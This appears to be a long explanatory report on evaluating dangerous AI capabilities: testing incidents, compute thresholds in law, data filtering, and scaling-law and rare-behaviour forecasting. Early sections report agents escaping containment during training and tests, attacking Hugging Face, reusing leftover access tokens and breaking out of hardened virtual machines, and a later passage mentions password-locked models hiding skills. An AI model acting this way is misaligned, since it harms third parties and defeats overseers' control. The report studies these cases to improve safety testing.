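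The September escape happened during training, as did the first warning signs in May. A developer that stopped testing for dangerous capabilities would still face this risk, because training can also involve running a capable model with tools for long periods. Escapes also make testing harder. OpenAI could not run tool-based evaluations of its strongest models during the pause. The AI Security Institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October.

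### What a successful test leaves behind

A test can also cause harm even when nothing escapes. If a model passes a hacking test, the evaluator has a working attack. The agents in OpenAI's tests also found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product made by JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog so that it could fix them.

Attack tools can outlast the run that produced them. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found decryption material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

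If a biological test elicits a correct laboratory protocol, no patch can make it stop working, as one can for a cyberattack that depends on a software flaw. Evaluators can limit who sees the protocol and delete the files, but the people who graded it will still know what it said. With child abuse imagery, the law may bar evaluators from producing the output at all.

Measuring the most a model can do may also require making a more dangerous version of it, as OpenAI did when it trained a version of gpt-oss on biology. Anyone who stole that version would have had the extra capability without doing the training. The added risk was smaller because OpenAI was about to release the original weights and a well-funded attacker could have repeated the training. If the model were closed, a thief would get unreleased weights with the safeguards already removed.

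Such versions can be hard to track. OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. It has since moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies available elsewhere.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* raises the problem that some elicitation methods may be too sensitive to share. An attacker can use a prompt that reliably gets past a model's refusals, or training examples that improve its advice on pathogens, just as well as an evaluator can. But there are also good reasons to publish a capability score together with the elicitation methods behind it. One compromise is to publish the token budget, the number of attempts and the general kind of training, and show the prompts and data only to trusted reviewers. Other readers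 could then see how hard the evaluators had tried, but could not check the work themselves.

Finally, somebody may have to read the output, which can be distressing when the test is about graphic violence or sexual abuse. Grading a model properly may mean reading hundreds of examples. Automated graders can do much of this reading, but they make mistakes. METR's team had to rely heavily on AI agents to get through the Hugging Face transcripts and described the agents as often unreliable. So people would still need to check some of the worst material.

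### The case for testing anyway

A developer that skips these tests may release a dangerous model without knowing it. AISI argues that its job is to find behaviour like this before more capable models are widely deployed. Evidence about capability also helps developers decide when to take more care. After OpenAI determined on 7 August that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it began to require monitoring whenever the model used tools, including outside training and tests.

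OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new evaluations. Without testing, developers would discover more problems during use, after people had started to rely on the model.

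This is a good argument for finding out what a model can do, but it doesn't justify the way these tests were run. AISI discovered the attack on the open-source project three days after the activity began, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The argument also doesn't show that an evaluator has to elicit the dangerous behaviour if a safer method would give the same answer.

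Containment has improved since July. OpenAI now keeps frontier training off the live internet and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. AISI now requires teams to justify internet access, and it is adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. These measures directly address the mistakes behind the summer's incidents. Irregular's mistake was probably the easiest to prevent, since checking the network connection before the test would have caught it.

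These precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Cutting off the internet makes a hacking test less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a low score becomes harder to interpret. The containment also has to be tested, and for OpenAI this meant eliciting dangerous hacking ability. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

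Better containment can greatly reduce the risk that a test will harm strangers. It can also help stop later agents from reusing attack tools, if evaluators erase the environment after each run. But it does much less to limit the harm from sensitive methods that evaluators have already shared, or the harm to people who have to read abusive material. Tighter security makes a model without safeguards less likely to be stolen, but the model still exists as long as the developer keeps it.

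## What do declared compute, data and design reveal?

The lowest rung of the ladder is reading a developer's description of a model. This doesn't put anyone's computers at risk, and some laws already depend on what developers declare.

A model's design can rule out some dangerous capabilities. A model that outputs only protein sequences can't coach a novice through laboratory work, though it might still help an expert. A language model without tools can't run the attack code it writes, but anyone who can send it prompts can connect it to agent software that can. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that an agent's capability depends as much on this software as on the model. Intended use is even weaker evidence than design. The bank's chatbot could write a lasagne recipe regardless of what the bank intended. Compute and training data, which researchers have studied in some detail, are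 more informative.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run performs. For a language model the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. In a forward pass, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

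For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.86 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (6.86 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11), or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The actual figure was about 3.1 × 10^22, which implies a multiplier of 8.32 instead of 6. The figure was higher mostly because the software discarded some activations to save memory and recomputed them later.

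Both figures are hundreds of times below any legal threshold, so the gap doesn't matter for these models, but it could for a larger one. If the formula gives 8 × 10^24 operations and the run has the same overhead, the hardware performs about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds and change the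 threshold. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

The United States has no equivalent federal rule. A 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the government revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, uses the same threshold. It covers models that are general in design and trained on broad data, so a specialised protein model would probably fall outside it however much compute its training used. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the main duties as written governance frameworks and safety incident reports, with the focus on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

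New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The state opened its registration portal in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law that also starts in 2027, so of the three states' laws, only California's is now in force.

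### Why compute works as a filter

Compute is a practical measure for regulators because it is a single number, developers plan it in advance, and large training runs need hardware and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide. Models trained with more compute also tend to score higher on tests. Regulators can therefore use a compute threshold to pick out a short list of models for closer testing before anyone has elicited anything from them. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above the EU's threshold.

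However, training compute doesn't show what a model learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with the same architecture on the same number of tokens, using almost the same compute for each. A compute threshold would treat these models alike, but some knew much less than others about hazardous biology because the researchers had removed that material from their training data.

If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary tests and paperwork. If a dangerous model stays below it, the law may not require any tests at all. This favours a fairly low threshold, but more models will exceed a low threshold as developers use more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, and a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review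 it regularly. Raising the threshold would keep the number of models above it small. But training methods also improve, so a model below the new threshold may be able to do what only models above it could do a few years earlier.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for a first screening but are not enough by themselves. That seems right, since there are known ways around them.

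### Staying below the line

Fine-tuning can push a model's total training compute over a regulatory threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^24, neither stage crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the total does. The EU's rules add the stages together because they count activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's law similarly counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

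Counting every small fine-tune would be impractical, because people publish fine-tuned models by the tens of thousands. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that the American order count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 per cent of the original compute. They reasoned that a 2 per cent drop in a model's prediction error is about the smallest that researchers can reliably detect. Under a standard scaling law, that drop requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 per cent more.

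This test is sensible for general ability but poor for a particular dangerous skill. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved some task scores with 0.1 to 1 per cent. A developer or a thief could train a model on one hazardous subject with far less than 15 per cent.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models in one comparison matched ordinary models with 60 per cent less compute, and they recommend that regulators allow for up to about tenfold savings in compute. At that upper limit, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could deserve the same attention as an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^25.

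New York tried to address this directly in the first version of its RAISE Act, which also covered distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The legislature has since repealed and replaced that version, and the new definition of a frontier model is based on the 10^26 figure.

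Developers can also reuse parts of an existing model. In model expansion, they add weights to a small trained model instead of training a larger one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this cuts training compute by between 20 and 76 per cent. With a 76 per cent cut, a model that would normally need 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need only 4.8 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold. These estimates are rough because most of the experiments behind them had other purposes.

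### Ten thousand times more inference

Inference is the running of a trained model, and none of the threshold regimes that Ansari compares in *Beyond Training* counts the computation that users spend on it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb to show how much this could matter:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

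If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, is given 10,000 times the usual inference, that is four extra orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The equivalent training exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform roughly like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26, FLOP. Ord rounds this up to 10^27.

The exponent of 0.7 comes from research in which ten times more inference often helped as much as 10^0.5 to 10^1 times more pre-training. The same model would perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP if the exponent were 0.5, or 10^28 FLOP if it were 1. Even the lower figure is ten times the EU's threshold.

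The main weakness in the example is that many methods of using extra inference stop helping at some point. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times more inference. A model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might level off early, as the oldest model did on The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulated network. The benefit also depends on the task, and is greatest where the model can check its answers, as in mathematics and programming.

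Cost limits how widely anyone could do this. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the enlarged version costs $100. A company could not offer that to millions of customers for free, but an attacker with one valuable target might pay it.

Ord sees no easy way to include inference in a compute threshold. Whether a model crossed such a threshold would depend partly on how people used it, so the developer could not know at release whether it would. One alternative is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would cover the model in the example, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of training qualify.

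### Checking what developers declare

Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures they receive. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to verify these figures or detect undisclosed training runs.

Cloud companies' billing records already offer a partial check on declared compute. They show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which puts an upper limit on the compute used. The Nvidia H100 chips that O'Brien and colleagues used have a theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations a second at the project's numerical precision. Even at that speed, reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2.8 million chip-hours. The project needed about 15,600 chip-hours per model, so billing records could show that it was far below the threshold without relying on the researchers'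 own estimate.

This only works with complete records. A developer may own its data centres or split a run between several cloud companies, and a single company's bills would then miss most of it. Other methods have gaps as well:

| Method | What it can do now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Software that classifies workloads | Identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
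| Power monitoring | Detects large computing facilities | Cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Meters built into chips | Existing chips have performance counters | The counters are for debugging and do not resist tampering |

Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Even a perfect meter would miss distillation from somebody else's model, because that model would have been trained on other machines.

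### Removing knowledge from the data

Declared data is more useful as evidence that a model lacks a capability, as with the model trained only on legal contracts. O'Brien and colleagues tested how far that inference holds.

The researchers wanted models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons but were otherwise normal. They used a language model to help compile a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms. The stricter of their two main filters discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main training stage. The other filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which restored some of them. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

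The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts. A model can score 46 per cent on the original test just by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question text. They also ran a version in which the model rated the likelihood of each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either version.

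| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Filter with classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder format and lost little general knowledge. They still scored above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because the clean-up missed some shortcuts. The unfiltered model was not very good at these questions either, so the experiment removed a modest amount of knowledge from a fairly weak model.

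The researchers also fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers, over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models still substantially resisted learning the material. Their resistance lasted more than ten times longer than that of models that had learned the material and then received protective training such as circuit-breaking. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid the circuit-breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

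The amount of training data a model needs before it shows an ability can help assessors distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a password-locked model's performance with a single demonstration. A model that needs hundreds of millions of tokens is probably learning the subject for the first time. The comparison is loose, because the locked models were hiding skills such as coding rather than specialist facts, but the difference in the amount of data is very large.

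This barrier can be overcome, though. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who got that far could continue at little extra expense. They suspect that good training material would be harder to obtain than computing time. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

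Attackers may not need to retrain the model. The researchers wrote another 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit-breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Filtered data is therefore much weaker evidence about what a model could do with a search engine or a folder of papers than about what it knows. If the information is easy to find, the model adds less danger by repeating it, but it could still help a novice understand and apply it.

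O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking would probably be difficult to filter out, since much of the skill overlaps with ordinary programming and a developer could hardly remove all code from the training data.

### Later work on filtering

Removing whole documents from training data can leave useful fragments in the documents that remain. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

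The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of only about 30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for applying this to frontier models, although those are vastly larger than the models tested.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on data with medical text filtered out, and periodically adjusted the weights during training to make the models worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's performance as after filtering alone. So if a developer declares only that it removed certain data, but also suppressed the knowledge in this way, the knowledge may be harder to restore than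 the declaration suggests.

Biological models are a more direct test, because developers already filter their training data for safety. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so it is hard to tell how much protection the filtering gave. The paper therefore compares protein models of several sizes trained with and without filtering, and measures the compute needed to recover the abilities lost to filtering.

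Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons for commercial language models. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it or how they checked the result. A developer that says it filtered hazardous biology may have missed 2 per cent of the relevant documents or half of them. An assessor would need the filter's measured miss rate, permission to search the training data for what got through, and evidence of how quickly the finished model relearns the subject.

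## How far can capability be forecast from smaller models and past trends?

Well before a model exists, its developer usually knows how much compute and data it will use. If smaller models built in the same way have improved steadily with size, the developer can extend the trend to estimate how well the new one will perform. Nobody has to run the new model to make this forecast, so the forecast can't cause an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It also leaves time to prepare containment and safeguards.

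However, almost every such trend relies on test scores that evaluators got by eliciting capabilities from earlier models. Forecasting therefore avoids elicitation only for the new model.

### From compute to loss

Language models learn by predicting the next token. If a model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and its loss on a text is the average over all the tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model with a loss of 0.99 has a perplexity of about 2.7, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

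A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler notation is

loss = E + A / P^r + B / D^s

where P is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find E, A, B, r and s by training small models and fitting the curve to their results. If a developer splits its compute C between size and data in the best way, the loss above E shrinks in proportion to C^(−rs/(r+s)). With r and s both at 0.3 (figures chosen for illustration), ten times more compute would cut the loss above E by about 29 per cent.

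Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss follows such a law over many orders of magnitude, but later researchers often struggled to reproduce the laws with small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues blame poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The researchers could see no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but they got an accurate one with 256.

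Their law, fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, still worked at 268 million but was less successful when extended much further. When they repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely different values for E. So even loss, the easiest thing to forecast, is uncertain for models far larger than any yet trained.

### From loss to task scores

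A small, steady improvement in prediction can produce a sudden jump in a model's success rate on a task. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. If its chance of success on each step is 50 per cent, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the final scores of a few small models would conclude that models could not do the task and might never be able to.

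Researchers use the term "emergence" when scores stay near chance until models reach a certain scale and then rise. Some attribute this to all-or-nothing scoring, and on some tasks the jump does disappear under a smoother measure. But in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found a jump on two standard tests when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer. A smoother measure would also be of limited use to an assessor, because an attack that almost works may do no harm.

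Emergence is only one way that scores depart from a simple trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on just 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or showed no trend.

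The same task could also give different results in different experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose steadily as loss fell in one project but changed direction in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one question-answering task, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

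The 39 per cent comes from one study's models and tasks, so it is a poor guide to how many dangerous capabilities would scale smoothly. It does mean that an assessor can't assume a smooth trend for a new task without checking scores from several models.

A more encouraging result applies to developers that build several models from the same data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues describe a "perplexity-capability correspondence", which they credit to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025). Under this correspondence, models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities if they have equal loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues plotted scores on several easy tasks against loss, two architectures fell on the same line.

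A developer that had thoroughly tested one model could use this rule to infer what another model with the same data and loss could do, which would avoid the second dangerous test but not the first. The rule also fails when the data changes. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models differed from their unfiltered counterpart mainly in hazardous biology, and measuring loss on ordinary text would probably have missed most of that difference.

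Loss on general text is a weak guide to how models from different families compare in capability. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, compared 18 reasoning models on six hard tests in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The correlation between the models' ranking by loss and their ranking by score was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

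They got 0.81 with a different method. They ran each model over worked solutions to the test questions and recorded how well it predicted each token, giving extra weight to tokens that were rare or that the model was unsure about. They then used scores on other tests to learn which of these measurements mattered. The assessed model reads solutions but doesn't have to write any. To use the method for a dangerous task, though, an assessor would need correct solutions to that task, which are themselves hazardous.

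### The score that nearly all models stay below

Many forecasts predict a typical score, but an assessor needs to know roughly how well a model could do after skilled further training, since a thief or a customer might do that training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this upper limit in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, some 2,000 of which they tested themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and most are post-trained, meaning that someone trained a base model further, for example to follow instructions or to work in a particular field.

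For each of six tests, they drew a capability boundary: the score that 98 per cent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. They avoided using the single highest score because freak results are common in this kind of data. The boundary has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor is y₀, the ceiling is y₀ + L, β sets how steeply the curve rises, and a sets where along the compute axis it does so. The fitting procedure penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for passing a certain distance below a model's score as for passing the same distance above it. This pushes the curve upwards until only about 2 per cent of the models lie above it.

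These are the estimated boundaries for models trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's legal threshold:

| Test | What it covers | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Assorted difficult reasoning | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional and academic knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
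| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

These parameters, invented for illustration, reproduce the MMLU-Pro figure: y₀ = 0.10, L = 0.80, a = −28.48 and β = 1.2. At 10^24 FLOP, z is 24, so a + βz is 0.32. The S-curve converts 0.32 to 0.579, which puts the boundary at 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.579 = 0.563, or about 56 per cent. With the same parameters, the boundary would be 33 per cent at 10^23 FLOP and 76 per cent at 10^25.

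If better training methods raised a by 0.6, the boundary at 10^24 FLOP would rise from 56 to 67 per cent with no extra compute. A developer could reach any given score with about a third of the compute it needed before. A forecast based on the old curve would be too low for every new model.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this by dividing the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and measured what share of the next period's models stayed below it. On four of the six tests (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), that share was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent.

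An error of 2 percentage points is large here, because only 2 per cent of new models are meant to fall above the boundary. If 96 per cent fall below it, twice as many are above it as intended. Across all six tests, the curve's average error on new models was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Including compute therefore clearly helps, though by less than the headline figure suggests.

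The tests also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already used. They show that a boundary can hold for several months among models of familiar size, but they are much weaker evidence about models larger than any before, which are usually the ones a frontier developer wants to forecast.

Mathematics was an exception. The boundary kept rising, and new models exceeded the old one more often than expected. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of the data, and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Models of the same size can be trained with different amounts of compute, and part of both rises may come from training small models on more text, but the rise was still much larger on MATH Level 5.

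They found a likely reason by comparing base models with post-trained ones. On knowledge tests, base models already scored close to the boundary, so post-training added little. On mathematics and instruction-following, base models scored far below it, which left much more room for new post-training methods to raise scores.

None of the six tests measures a dangerous capability, but if the pattern carries over, compute should predict how much a model knows about pathogens better than how well it can hack. Hacking is more like mathematics, since a model can practise on problems with checkable answers. Less reliable forecasts for hacking would be unfortunate, because the most serious testing accidents have involved hacking.

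### Forecasting agents by date

Developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, so outsiders often have to forecast from release dates. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the best score any model would have reached by a given time. For their main forecasts, they fitted a straight line from release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted an S-curve from that rating to scores on the test of interest.

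The methods were tested on 38 models by fitting each method to older releases and predicting the scores of newer ones. The two-step method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, against 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Another version had an error of 8.2 points, but it needed results from many benchmarks, and these were not available for every frontier model. Some of the test windows covered only two months, so these errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead.

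Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For the low-elicitation forecast, they gave every model the same simple agent software with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. For the high-elicitation forecast, they also used the best published results.

| Test | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | 90% score with high elicitation |
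|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 |

They also forecast a score of 0.73 by January 2026 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Their best guess for when AI would reach that level was December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The width of the interval, nearly eight years, reflects the lack of data and makes the forecast of little use to a developer for planning.

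The software forecast for January 2026 turned out slightly high. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The hacking forecast looks too slow. Pimpale and colleagues did not expect models with standard elicitation to reach 90 per cent on Cybench until June 2027, but by July 2026 OpenAI's models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym and broken into Hugging Face. The comparison is indirect, but these are probably harder tests of hacking than Cybench, so a model that can do this should solve most of Cybench easily.

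Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because their method did not account for recent gains from giving models more computation when they answer. A new technique like this can change the slope of a trend that had looked straight for years. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. A straight line fitted to the scores of models from both before and after that date would underestimate later progress.

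The trend may have changed again in 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses the scores Anthropic measured for its model Claude Mythos Preview on the same index to argue that the company made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. That may be a single jump rather than a faster trend. Forecasters can't tell which until there are more models, so any warning would come late.

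### Skills that no current model has

All these methods need some models that can already do part of the task. If every existing model scores zero, there is no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues tried to work around this problem in 2024 by fine-tuning models.

They modelled emergence as a line that stays flat and then bends upwards:

score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

Here B is the score from guessing, A is how fast scores rise after the bend, and E is the loss at which the rise begins (a different quantity from the E in the scaling law). A model whose loss is above E scores no better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models on a task, the bend moved towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. They therefore found the bend for several amounts of data, fitted a curve through those points, and extended it back to almost no data to predict when a model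 without fine-tuning, given only a few examples in its prompt, would start to succeed.

They tested this on four language benchmarks where larger models had already crossed the bend. They fitted the curve using only 3-billion-parameter models and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss. On two benchmarks, they could predict the bend from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, and on the other two, with about half.

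This is a short warning period. If frontier training compute doubles about every six months, as in the estimate Ansari cites, a factor of four in compute gives a year's notice and a factor of two gives six months. A margin of 0.1 in loss is also fairly loose. For a harder programming test, Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. Meta would have needed a model with about 325 billion parameters (plausible range 250 to 500 billion) to reach that loss. Nobody trained that model, so the prediction remains untested.

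Snell and colleagues did not know why fine-tuning moves the bend. It might bring out an ability the model already had or speed up a change inside the model. Other researchers have looked for internal features that form before a skill appears. Applying the method to a dangerous capability would also require fine-tuning many small models on examples of the dangerous task. The models would be weak, but the training data would be hazardous, and some of the models might become better at the task than any previous model of their size.

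### One query in a hundred thousand

Some failures are too rare for an ordinary test to catch. A model may refuse all of an evaluator's thousand requests for weapons advice and then answer one of the millions it gets after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test. This is mostly a forecast of propensity rather than capability, since the model has the information and usually declines to give it.

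A refusal is rarely certain. A model sent the same query many times might give a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, *p*. They estimate *p* for every query in the test set, take the ten highest values and convert each to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest queries, this score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so they fit a straight line and extend it.

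In practice, this means that the number of zeros in the odds shrinks by a constant factor. The first two rows of this example are invented, and the others follow from the method:

| How rare the query is | Chance of a harmful answer each time someone sends it |
|---|---|
| Riskiest 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Riskiest 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Riskiest 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| Riskiest 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

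An evaluator who sent each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly get no harmful answers. But if 100,000 users each sent a different query, the riskiest of those queries would produce a harmful answer about once in every 60 times it was sent.

Jones and colleagues used an Anthropic model without refusals to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested several of the company's Claude models on them. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. They erred more often on the safe side, with 34 per cent too low, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

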